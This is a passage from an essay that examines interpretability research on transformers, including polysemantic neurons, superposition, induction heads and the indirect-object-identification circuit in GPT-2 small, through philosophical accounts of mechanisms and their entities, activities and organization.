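But the neuron outputs zero in most places in an image. If it outputs zero throughout, Kaiser's requirement that entities engage in an activity seems to exclude it from the mechanism, even if later neurons depend on that zero output. She allows that some mechanisms need a property to stay the same, as when an ion channel remains open for a time. Staying at zero could arguably play a similar role.

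### Why the neuron basis is special

A neuron's output is one entry in a layer's activation vector. Treating that entry as a unit assumes that the vector's axes are better places to divide it than any others. The nonlinear function justifies this assumption. Without it, two successive layers would compute $W_2W_1x$, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_2W_1x = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)x$$

The network on the right gives the same outputs, but each entry of its middle vector can be a mixture of the old entries. The individual neurons would then depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

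An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each entry separately, removes most of this freedom. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the middle vector $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating it back then gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$, so the rotation has changed what the network computes. We can still reorder the neurons, or rescale each one by a positive factor and compensate in the next layer, but in general we can't mix them.

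In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for them. The transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, which makes it harder to divide.

A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. GeLU, a nonlinearity common in language models, only somewhat concentrates meaning in individual neurons, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). SoLU multiplies $x$ by $\mathrm{softmax}(x)$, so that neurons in the same layer suppress one another. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), this encourages each neuron to respond to a single concept, but few transformers use SoLU.

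### When a neuron's boundary is not enough

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization for this neuron produces images of whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than anything the three have in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron in another vision network, ResNet50, responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

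A polysemantic neuron has the same kind of boundary, weights and activity as a curve detector, so it is still an entity by Kaiser's checklist. But neuron 4e:55 can belong to one mechanism for recognizing cats and another for recognizing cars, and a diagram that gives it a single node doesn't separate the two. Olah and colleagues point out that if two neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately.

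Several neurons can also share a single role. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Each of these neurons is both too small and too large a unit for explaining how the network recognizes cars, because it carries only part of the car feature and also carries information about dogs.

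Like membranes and skin in biology, then, the architecture's boundaries are not a reliable guide to a mechanism's components, because they separate neurons but not roles.

### Five features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues call the spreading of the car feature superposition. They suggest that it saves neurons, since later layers can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. To show how this could work, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data. One of them receives five numbers, $x_1$ to $x_5$, and treats each as a feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the five numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct them:

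$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction in the plane that represents feature $i$. Training reduces the squared errors in $x'$, with larger penalties for errors on more important features.

When the features are never zero, the network stores the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and does not store the others. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart.

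Suppose that these directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Its two neighbours then receive $\cos 72° = 0.31$ each, and the other two features receive $\cos 144° = -0.81$:

$$W^\top h = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

ReLU removes the negative numbers, but the two values of 0.31 remain as interference. A negative bias can remove these too, and the trained networks use a slight one, with longer directions to compensate. Cancelling the interference completely in this example would require directions with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. The network would then reconstruct an input of 1 exactly, but it would turn an input of 0.5 into 0.28 and output 0 for any input below 0.31. Without ReLU, the negative interference would also count as error, so a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

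The scheme breaks down when several features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1 and their directions have length 1, then

$$h = W_1 + W_3 = 0.62\,W_2$$

The network therefore reconstructs feature 2, which is absent, more strongly than either of the features that are present. This mistake does little harm overall because sparse features are rarely active together. At 90% sparsity, only about 8% of inputs have two or more of the five features active.

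The pentagon shows superposition but not polysemantic neurons, because its two-number layer has no privileged basis and rotating the pentagon changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network, with ten features and five neurons, and put a ReLU in its middle layer. When features were often active, each neuron represented one feature. At intermediate sparsity, the network contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. When features were very sparse, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

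The authors warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In this last network, for example, the middle ReLU only restricts how the network can encode information and does no useful computation. Barez and colleagues still classify superposition as a hypothesis in their 2026 survey. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can occur even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. If two neurons store two features along directions diagonal to the neuron axes, both neurons are polysemantic.

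### Is a direction an entity or a property?

If a network represents cars by a direction across several neurons, that direction may be a better unit of explanation than any single neuron, but this does not make it an entity.

A neuron's output is measured along one of the axes, which is itself a direction, so it might seem arbitrary to accept neurons as entities and reject other directions. The weights that write to a direction and read from it persist across inputs, which gives the direction some stability. A neuron in the next layer can respond selectively and consistently to a direction, so the direction affects later computation. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition noisily simulates a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. On this view, the car direction does what a dedicated neuron would do in the larger network.

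A direction, on the other hand, resembles a compass bearing. A wind has a speed towards the north-east, but north-east is not a part of the wind. Likewise, an activation's value along a direction describes the state of the layer. Every state has a value along each of infinitely many directions. In the pentagon, it is especially hard to treat directions as present or absent, because "feature 2 is moderately active" and "features 1 and 3 are fully active" can describe the same two numbers.

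A neuron is also more than an axis, because it has its own incoming weights and the nonlinear function acts on its total input separately from the others. A diagonal direction normally has no such operation of its own, so anything that affects it does so through the neurons it spans. This favours classifying the direction as a property of the layer's state, and the layer or its neurons as the entities that have it. A property can still matter to a mechanism, as the charge of a sodium ion does.

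Finding the direction reliably would not settle the question either. According to Joshi and colleagues, the claim that a structure can be uniquely recovered from the evidence is about what researchers can recover, "not about what entities exist". The proposal to use dictionary features as units therefore needs a further argument to show that those features are entities.

### Neurons in language models

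Polysemanticity appears to be common in language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2023 project that generated explanations for neurons in GPT-2 and tested how well they predicted activations. The predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.8 or better for over 1,000 neurons, but the explanations failed for the vast majority. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, got better predictions by grouping a neuron's activations by meaning and explaining each group separately. Their method still treats the neuron as the entity but doesn't assume that it has only one role.

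Neurons may still be good units for explaining a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They looked for a small set of units that would preserve the model's preference for the correct verb when they ablated all the others. They also checked that ablating the chosen units removed the preference.

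About 200 MLP neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were almost enough to pass both tests. This matched the dictionary features the researchers tested. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries from the MLP's output vector, which is computed one matrix multiplication later. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinearity gives the neurons a privileged basis, which the output vector lacks.

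The result shows that a few neurons can control verb agreement on simple, templated sentences, but not that each has a single meaning across all text. A polysemantic neuron can have one identifiable role in verb agreement and different roles elsewhere, so the result is compatible with the failure of most of the GPT-2 explanations.

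## Attention heads: the induction mechanism

MLP neurons cannot use a word from earlier in the text unless attention heads bring information about it to their position. The best-understood job of attention heads is continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, language models often predict "B". Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do this, and researchers call the later one an induction head.

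### Where to look and what to move

A head has four weight matrices, but Elhage and colleagues show that its output depends only on two products of them. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the head adds this to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

The softmax exponentiates the score of every position $j$ and divides each result by their total. ($W_{QK}$ can absorb the division by the square root of the head's dimension.)

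$W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head reads from. When $A_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that the head "attends" from position $i$ to position $j$. $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head moves from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. This use of "circuit" is narrower than the usual one, because each runs through a single head.

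The separation between where a head attends and what it moves can cause errors. In a model with one attention layer, a head might help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". But what it moves depends only on "keep", so it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. This also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models. A looser description, such as "this head completes idioms", would not have predicted them.

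### How two heads continue a pattern

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The simplest induction mechanism would handle this prompt as follows:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "Sally", it adds a transformed copy of the vector for "Aunt".
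2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query from "Aunt". The key at "Sally" now contains information about "Aunt", so the query and the key match.
3. The induction head copies "Sally" to the position of the second "Aunt", which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the embeddings of "Aunt" and "Sally", and let $P$ be the previous-token head's $W_{OV}$. If that head attends only to the previous position, and no other head intervenes, the stream at "Sally" becomes $e_B + Pe_A$. Ignoring whatever the early head has added at the second "Aunt", the induction head's score for "Sally" is then

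$$e_A^\top W_{QK}(e_B + Pe_A) = e_A^\top W_{QK}\,e_B + e_A^\top W_{QK}P\,e_A$$

The first term depends on how the head's weights pair "Aunt" with "Sally". A one-layer model has only this term, so it can copy a word only to places where its training makes the word plausible. The second term is large if $W_{QK}P$ matches each token with itself. It doesn't depend on "Sally", so the mechanism also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because one head's output changes another head's keys.

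The head's attention to "Sally" depends on the scores of all the positions, because the softmax normalizes across them. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 5 and nine other positions have scores of 0. The head then gives "Sally" 94% of its attention. If the text had also mentioned "Aunt Mary", and "Mary" also scored 5, each name would get 49%. The attention to "Sally" would fall by about half even though its key and the query had stayed the same.

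### Evidence from small models

Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They first searched the weights for heads that compose, and found that one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, affected the keys of several second-layer heads. To test what these later heads did, they ran the model on a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token.

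They then checked the weights for signs of copying and matching. A positive eigenvalue of the full OV circuit, which maps input tokens to output scores, means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. A head that copies should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues in this circuit, and a head that matches tokens with themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues in the QK term. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme on both measures.

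The researchers had picked out the heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee this result, because a strong interaction could have had either sign. A more serious limitation is that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, so a matrix can have them and still lower the scores of some tokens.

The researchers later found a bug in the code for their composition diagram. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism therefore needs at least two heads, and even a tiny model can use more.

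Weights are harder to read in larger models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum in how well heads meet these conditions, with a clear subset well above chance.

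"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads may explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. The paper measures this ability by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens. Across 34 transformers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. An architectural change that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when the improvement occurred. The study included more than 50,000 ablations of heads, and in small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

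Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but as "medium" and correlational for large models. Something else that develops during the same part of training could produce the correlation.

### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads

Many people use "in-context learning" for a different ability, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples illustrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled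 answers. A head scored high if this restored the correct answer.

The sets of induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures. But the scores were correlated, since function-vector heads typically had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile. The researchers therefore spared the top heads of each type when they ablated the other.

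On 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy only a little. In models with more than a billion parameters, the effect was about the same as that of ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models above 345 million parameters, however, ablating induction heads increased loss more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew.

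There is therefore no single figure for how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. They seem to contribute little independently to learning tasks from examples in the larger models, but more to the general fall in loss. The experiment does not fully separate copying tokens from encoding a task, because the heads that Yin and Steinhardt spared also had fairly high induction scores. If such a head does both, sparing it preserves both abilities.

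### Head, pattern and movement

A head's weights stay the same for every prompt, but it computes a new attention pattern for each one. The pattern is a grid of numbers, so it is a short-lived state rather than an activity. The head's activities during a run are comparing queries with keys and then moving information in the resulting proportions.

An induction head can attend to a token without moving much information from it. When the head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the start of the text, where the value vector is small, and moves almost nothing. Experimenters can also separate attending from moving deliberately. The ablation method in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets the selected heads' outputs to zero but leaves their queries, keys and attention patterns unchanged, so the heads still attend but move nothing. An attention pattern therefore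 shows where a head attended, but not whether attending there affected the prediction.

On the natural reading, the head is an entity and moving information is its activity. The head's weights persist, so it is a continuant on Kaiser's checklist. The weights also give it the properties it needs for matching and copying. The residual stream takes part passively. Attending is then the first stage of the activity, and the attention pattern is the state in which that stage ends.

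"Induction head" could also name a disposition, a tendency to do something under certain conditions. Olsson and colleagues define the term this way, by what a head does when researchers present repeated random tokens. But an unexercised disposition cannot be a component of a mechanism in Kaiser's sense. The disposition to continue patterns also doesn't belong to the induction head alone. Without an earlier head to supply information about the previous token, the induction head's query would have nothing useful to match. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly point out that an induction head is only one component of the path from input to output. The disposition more plausibly belongs to the two heads together, and each contributes through its weights.

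A third possibility is that a head is just an operation that only the network as a whole performs. The weights would then be constants in the operation's definition. The original description of the transformer somewhat supports this view, since it never gives each head a separate output.

The view that an attention head is simply the operation it performs has difficulty describing changes during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. To say that one head changed its role, they had to identify it independently of what it was doing. If the head were simply the operation, one operation would have disappeared and another would have replaced it. A defender of this view could answer that the network persisted and its operations changed. That answer is consistent, but it leaves out the useful fact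 that both operations used the same set of weights. Treating the head as an entity keeps this fact, provided that "induction head" names a role and not a permanent kind of head.

### Where one head ends

If a head is an entity, it should have a boundary, and the softmax helps provide one. Each head applies its own softmax to its own scores, so mixing the scores of two heads generally changes what the network computes. The elementwise nonlinearity separates neurons in a similar way.

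Inside the head, the divisions are less definite. For any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size,

$$(M^{-\top}W_Q)^\top(MW_K) = W_Q^\top W_K$$

We can therefore change the queries and keys without changing the attention scores, and a similar change to $W_V$ and $W_O$ doesn't change the output. So a single entry of a key vector, unlike a neuron, is a poor candidate for a part. The products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are better candidates. But in models that use rotary position embeddings, one fixed $W_{QK}$ no longer determines the scores, because these models rotate queries and keys by amounts that depend on position.

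Heads can also combine into units that are not separate components of the architecture. When head 2 moves information that head 1 has already moved, and the attention patterns are held fixed, the pair has the combined pattern $A^{2}A^{1}$ and the combined matrix $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$, so its contribution has the same form as a single head's. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. In the Aunt Sally example, the previous-token head moves information about "Aunt" to "Sally", and the induction head can then move it to the second "Aunt". This is separate from K-composition, in which the earlier head changes where the later one attends.

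A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads and 9,504 possible virtual heads, each made of two ordinary heads. Elhage and colleagues measured the effect of virtual heads in the two-layer model by holding the attention patterns fixed and comparing runs with and without them. The virtual heads made little difference, though the researchers suspect that they matter more in larger models.

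A virtual head is better described as two heads acting in sequence, which makes it part of the mechanism's organization rather than an entity. It has a pattern and an OV matrix, but these are not enough to make it an entity, because it has no weights or softmax of its own and no one can change it without changing one of the two heads or the connection between them.

Grouped-query attention also weakens the boundary between heads. Many recent models save memory by letting several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 heads share eight pairs. Each head still has its own query matrix, softmax and output weights, so it can attend to different positions and write different information. But a researcher who edits a shared key matrix changes four heads at once.

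### Jobs spread over several heads

A single attention job might belong to no single head. Suppose one head attends equally to positions $p$ and $q$, while another attends only to $q$ and writes with half the strength and the opposite sign. If $W$ is the first head's OV matrix, their outputs sum to

$$W\left(\tfrac12 x_p + \tfrac12 x_q\right) - \tfrac12 Wx_q = \tfrac12 Wx_p$$

Two attention heads can together move information only from position $p$, although neither attends only to $p$. Researchers call this attention superposition when a model uses overlapping combinations of heads to perform more attention tasks than it has heads. Ablating either head would disrupt this task, and probably others, without revealing what the pair does.

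In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction is at least spread across many heads. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues intervened on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. They attribute some of this spread to backup heads compensating for the heads they intervened on. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Compensation alone does not establish superposition, because heads that duplicate one another would also produce it.

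Their method explains attention through pairs of features instead of whole heads. It uses sparse autoencoders to approximate the stream at each position as a sum of feature directions. If feature $a$ has activation $f_a$ at position $i$, and feature $b$ has activation $g_b$ at position $j$, the attention score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b \left(v_a^\top W_{QK}\,v_b\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

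Here $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the features' directions. The number in brackets depends only on the head's weights and these directions, so it is the same for every prompt. It measures the head's disposition, which is how strongly the head would respond if the two features occurred together. The activations, $f_a$ and $g_b$, show whether the features occur together in a given prompt, and so whether the disposition is exercised.

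At the second "Aunt", the important heads gave higher attention scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where these heads computed their scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The heads that moved information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally" also responded to content, matching first names with the titles before them. The textbook description of a previous-token head, which attends by position, is too simple for these heads, though the researchers did not analyse the effect of position.

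One head can also make several matches at once. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matches a feature for "token after Mary", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles matches itself. Either match would direct attention towards "Sue", but the first more closely resembles induction. A circuit diagram with one node for the head would not distinguish the two matches.

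The feature-pair account therefore has finer parts, but it still needs heads. The bracketed numbers belong to particular heads, and each head's softmax still determines how much each score counts relative to the others, which the method does not explain automatically. The account is also only as good as the autoencoder's features.

Kamath and colleagues give another reason to keep individual heads in the explanation. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend more strongly if the colour fits and others if it does not. The same heads distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. Scaling up the output of one of these heads can flip the answer about the banana, but this does not show that the head determines the answer alone at its normal strength.

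This reuse suggests that a head is a stable part with a general ability, but two tasks are a small sample. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on one prompt and generally expect them to have other roles elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating individual heads in large models, based on tools that show how neurons and features activate across a whole dataset. Inspecting a head across a dataset could show whether one that looks like an induction head on repeated names does the same job in ordinary text.

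## Organization: the circuit for naming the indirect object

Induction needs only two heads in the right order. A larger mechanism, in which heads have different functions, shows more clearly how much their arrangement contributes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces one in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification (IOI).

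The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the indirect object ("Mary") minus the score of the subject ("John"). The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from templates, and the model scored the indirect object higher 99.3% of the time.

### Seven classes of heads

One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads do roughly this. Five token positions matter: IO ("Mary"), S1 (the first "John"), S1+1 (the token after it, "went"), S2 (the second "John"), and END (the final "to").

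| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | S1+1 | S1 | information about "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | S2 | S1 | where the earlier "John" is |
| Induction | 4 | S2 | S1+1 | also where the earlier "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 4 | END | S2 | a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | END | mostly IO | "Mary", which raises its score |
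| Negative name mover | 2 | END | mostly IO | the opposite, which lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | END | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The output of the induction heads helps to locate S1, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how. This role is unusual for induction heads. They would ordinarily copy the token after the first "John", but that token is "went", which is not useful in this task.

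The researchers found the classes by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. To test whether head A affects head B's query, they run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then rerun the original with A's output from the other version, hold the other heads' outputs fixed, and record B's new query. They insert only that query into a fresh run. If the logit difference falls, A's effect on B's query matters. Ordinary activation patching would also include A's effects through every head between the two.

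The S-inhibition heads turn out to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting these heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the wrong one. The formula gives the position signal more weight. With both signals inverted, it predicts −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model gave "John" the higher probability.

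### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. They left the MLPs running. They then evaluated the circuit against three criteria.

- **Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. Its logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the model's.
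- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference.
- **Minimality** requires every head to matter once some set of other heads is gone. Each did, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

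Faithfulness is the weakest of these criteria. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. It was much less complete, so a circuit can closely match the model's output without including everything the model uses.

The explanation supported a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting duplicate names, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time. Adding a third mention of John instead caused errors only 0.4% of the time.

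The mechanism includes more than the 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task. By the relevance criteria that Kaiser reviews, at least some of these MLPs are components, even though they are not in the circuit diagram.

### Connections, positions and depth

The circuit's causal organization is the graph of which heads read from which, with edges of different kinds. Previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, duplicate-token and induction heads mainly affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. A transmitter at a synapse binds only to receptors that fit it, but a head in a transformer can read from any head in an earlier layer, and the weights determine which of these possible effects are large. Whoever draws the graph must decide how large an effect has to be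 to count as an edge, which is the threshold problem Kaiser raises for interaction strength.

Token positions resemble spatial organization. Information at S2 cannot affect the prediction at END until a head moves it there, much as a neurotransmitter has no effect until it crosses the synaptic gap. But a neurotransmitter takes longer to cross a wider gap, while a head can reach the previous token or a much earlier one in a single step. S2 might also be the tenth token in one prompt and the fifteenth in another, whereas a heart valve stays in the same place.

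Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, describe classical mechanistic explanations as relying on enduring parts in a fixed configuration, often arranged in sequence. The IOI circuit only partly fits this description, because its heads endure and act in sequence but the positions they connect vary from sentence to sentence.

The order of the layers determines the order in which the heads act, which is one aspect of the circuit's temporal organization. The duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 and 3, the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10. A head cannot affect heads in earlier layers. The order of computation differs from the order of the words in the prompt, since each layer can process all the prompt's positions in parallel.

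Temporal organization also includes rate and duration, which have no equivalent in network depth. The network would produce the same answer on slower hardware, whereas a heart whose valves closed too slowly would fail to pump properly.

Changing the sentence to "When John and Mary went to the store" swaps the positions of the names, but the heads stay in the same layers and can keep the same connections. Position can therefore change without changing depth or the graph of connections. Depth and the graph are harder to separate from each other, because every connection between heads must run from an earlier layer to a later one.

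### The head or the head at a position

Wang and colleagues treat each node in their circuit as a head paired with a token position. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses similar notation, in which (3, 0, S2) means layer 3, head 0, at the second mention of the subject. Yet head 3.0 uses the same weights at every position.

Ignoring positions causes errors. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that many automatic methods add up a connection's importance over all positions. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, the two effects can cancel. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the IOI task, allowing effects to cancel changed about 17% of the top 1% of connections, while repeating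 one ranking on different samples of sentences changed only about 4%.

On another task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, circuits that took account of position needed orders of magnitude fewer connections for similar faithfulness. Treating a head at each position as its own unit is clearly better for describing what happens in a run, but it does not make each pair of head and position a separate entity.

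The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a single entity can appear more than once in a mechanism, performing different activities or repeating the same one. This applies to attention heads such as head 3.0, whose activity at S2 is a component of the IOI mechanism. The same head's activity at "store" may be irrelevant to the task, as the heart's sound is irrelevant to pumping.

Two interventions support distinguishing an attention head, which is an entity, from its activity at each token position. Researchers can ablate a head's output at S2 alone, so its activities at different positions are separable. But they cannot edit its weights for S2 alone, because any edit changes what the head would do at every position. A node such as (3, 0, S2) therefore combines an entity with one occurrence of its activity, which is partly why circuit diagrams don't sort components into entities and activities,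 as philosophers do.

### Explaining by connections alone

Perhaps organization can explain some things without the details of the parts. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that patterns of causal connection, analyzed with tools such as graph theory, can do this. Their example is network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in biological networks.

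In a well-known motif, the coherent feed-forward loop, gene X activates gene Y, and both activate gene Z. If Z needs both, a brief pulse of X will not switch Z on, because Y takes time to build up. This holds for any genes connected in this way.

The IOI circuit contains a similar shape. Information about the first "John" reaches S2 directly through the duplicate-token heads, and indirectly through the previous-token and induction heads by way of S1+1. Both routes lead to the S-inhibition heads, so we can predict from the graph that these heads are a bottleneck, without knowing how they work internally. The knockouts support this prediction, since removing all four heads from the circuit reduced its logit difference from 3.10 to 0.24.

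The shape of the graph doesn't show whether one of the two parallel routes can replace the other or the circuit needs both. Removing the duplicate-token heads left a logit difference of 0.60, and removing the induction heads left 0.97, so neither route can adequately replace the other. Likewise, the biological motif's behaviour depends not only on its shape but on whether Z needs both inputs or only one. The motif's characteristic delay has no counterpart in a forward pass, where nothing builds up over time.

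The connections also don't determine which name the model outputs. When Wang and colleagues inverted the signals from the S-inhibition heads without changing the model's weights, the model output "John" instead of "Mary". Levy and Bechtel's strategy can therefore explain the bottleneck, but explaining the answer "Mary" also requires knowing what the heads pass on and what effect it has. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) argues that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out some detail. On that view, the explanation of the bottleneck is still mechanistic, although it leaves out how the heads work.

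### Checking the wiring in the weights

Path patching finds connections by running the model on particular sentences. Researchers can also look for connections in the weights. Mechanistic Validity's *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism*, part of a software project's documentation, presents this as a way to verify the organization that the new mechanists require. For a connection from head A to the query of a later head B, it measures

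$$C(A \to B) = \frac{\lVert W_Q^B W_O^A \rVert_F}{\lVert W_Q^B \rVert_F\, \lVert W_O^A \rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If A writes along only one direction and B's query reads along only one, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case B's query cannot read anything directly from A.

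Real heads write and read along many directions, which makes the score harder to interpret. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, calculated a similar score from $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$. Pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers then split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each with one read direction and one write direction. A single part of S-inhibition head 8.6 had a score for name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for the parts of head 8.6.

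They also tested these connections by editing the weights. Deleting the highest-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head generally weakened the name mover's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" by 7% to 14%, although editing head 7.3 had little effect. This is better evidence than the score alone because it shows that the connection affects the name mover's attention on IOI sentences.

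Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, instead measured the overlap between the spaces that two heads write to and read from, regardless of the size of the weights. In GPT-2 small, the overlap ranges from 0 to 64. Two random spaces would average about 5.3, so a score above zero is not by itself evidence of a connection.

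Their 20 strongest links from outputs to queries include one from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. But the 20 strongest from outputs to values include none from the duplicate-token or induction heads to the S-inhibition heads, even though path patching had shown that connection to be important. Their method leaves out the MLPs and cannot show at which token position a connection operates.

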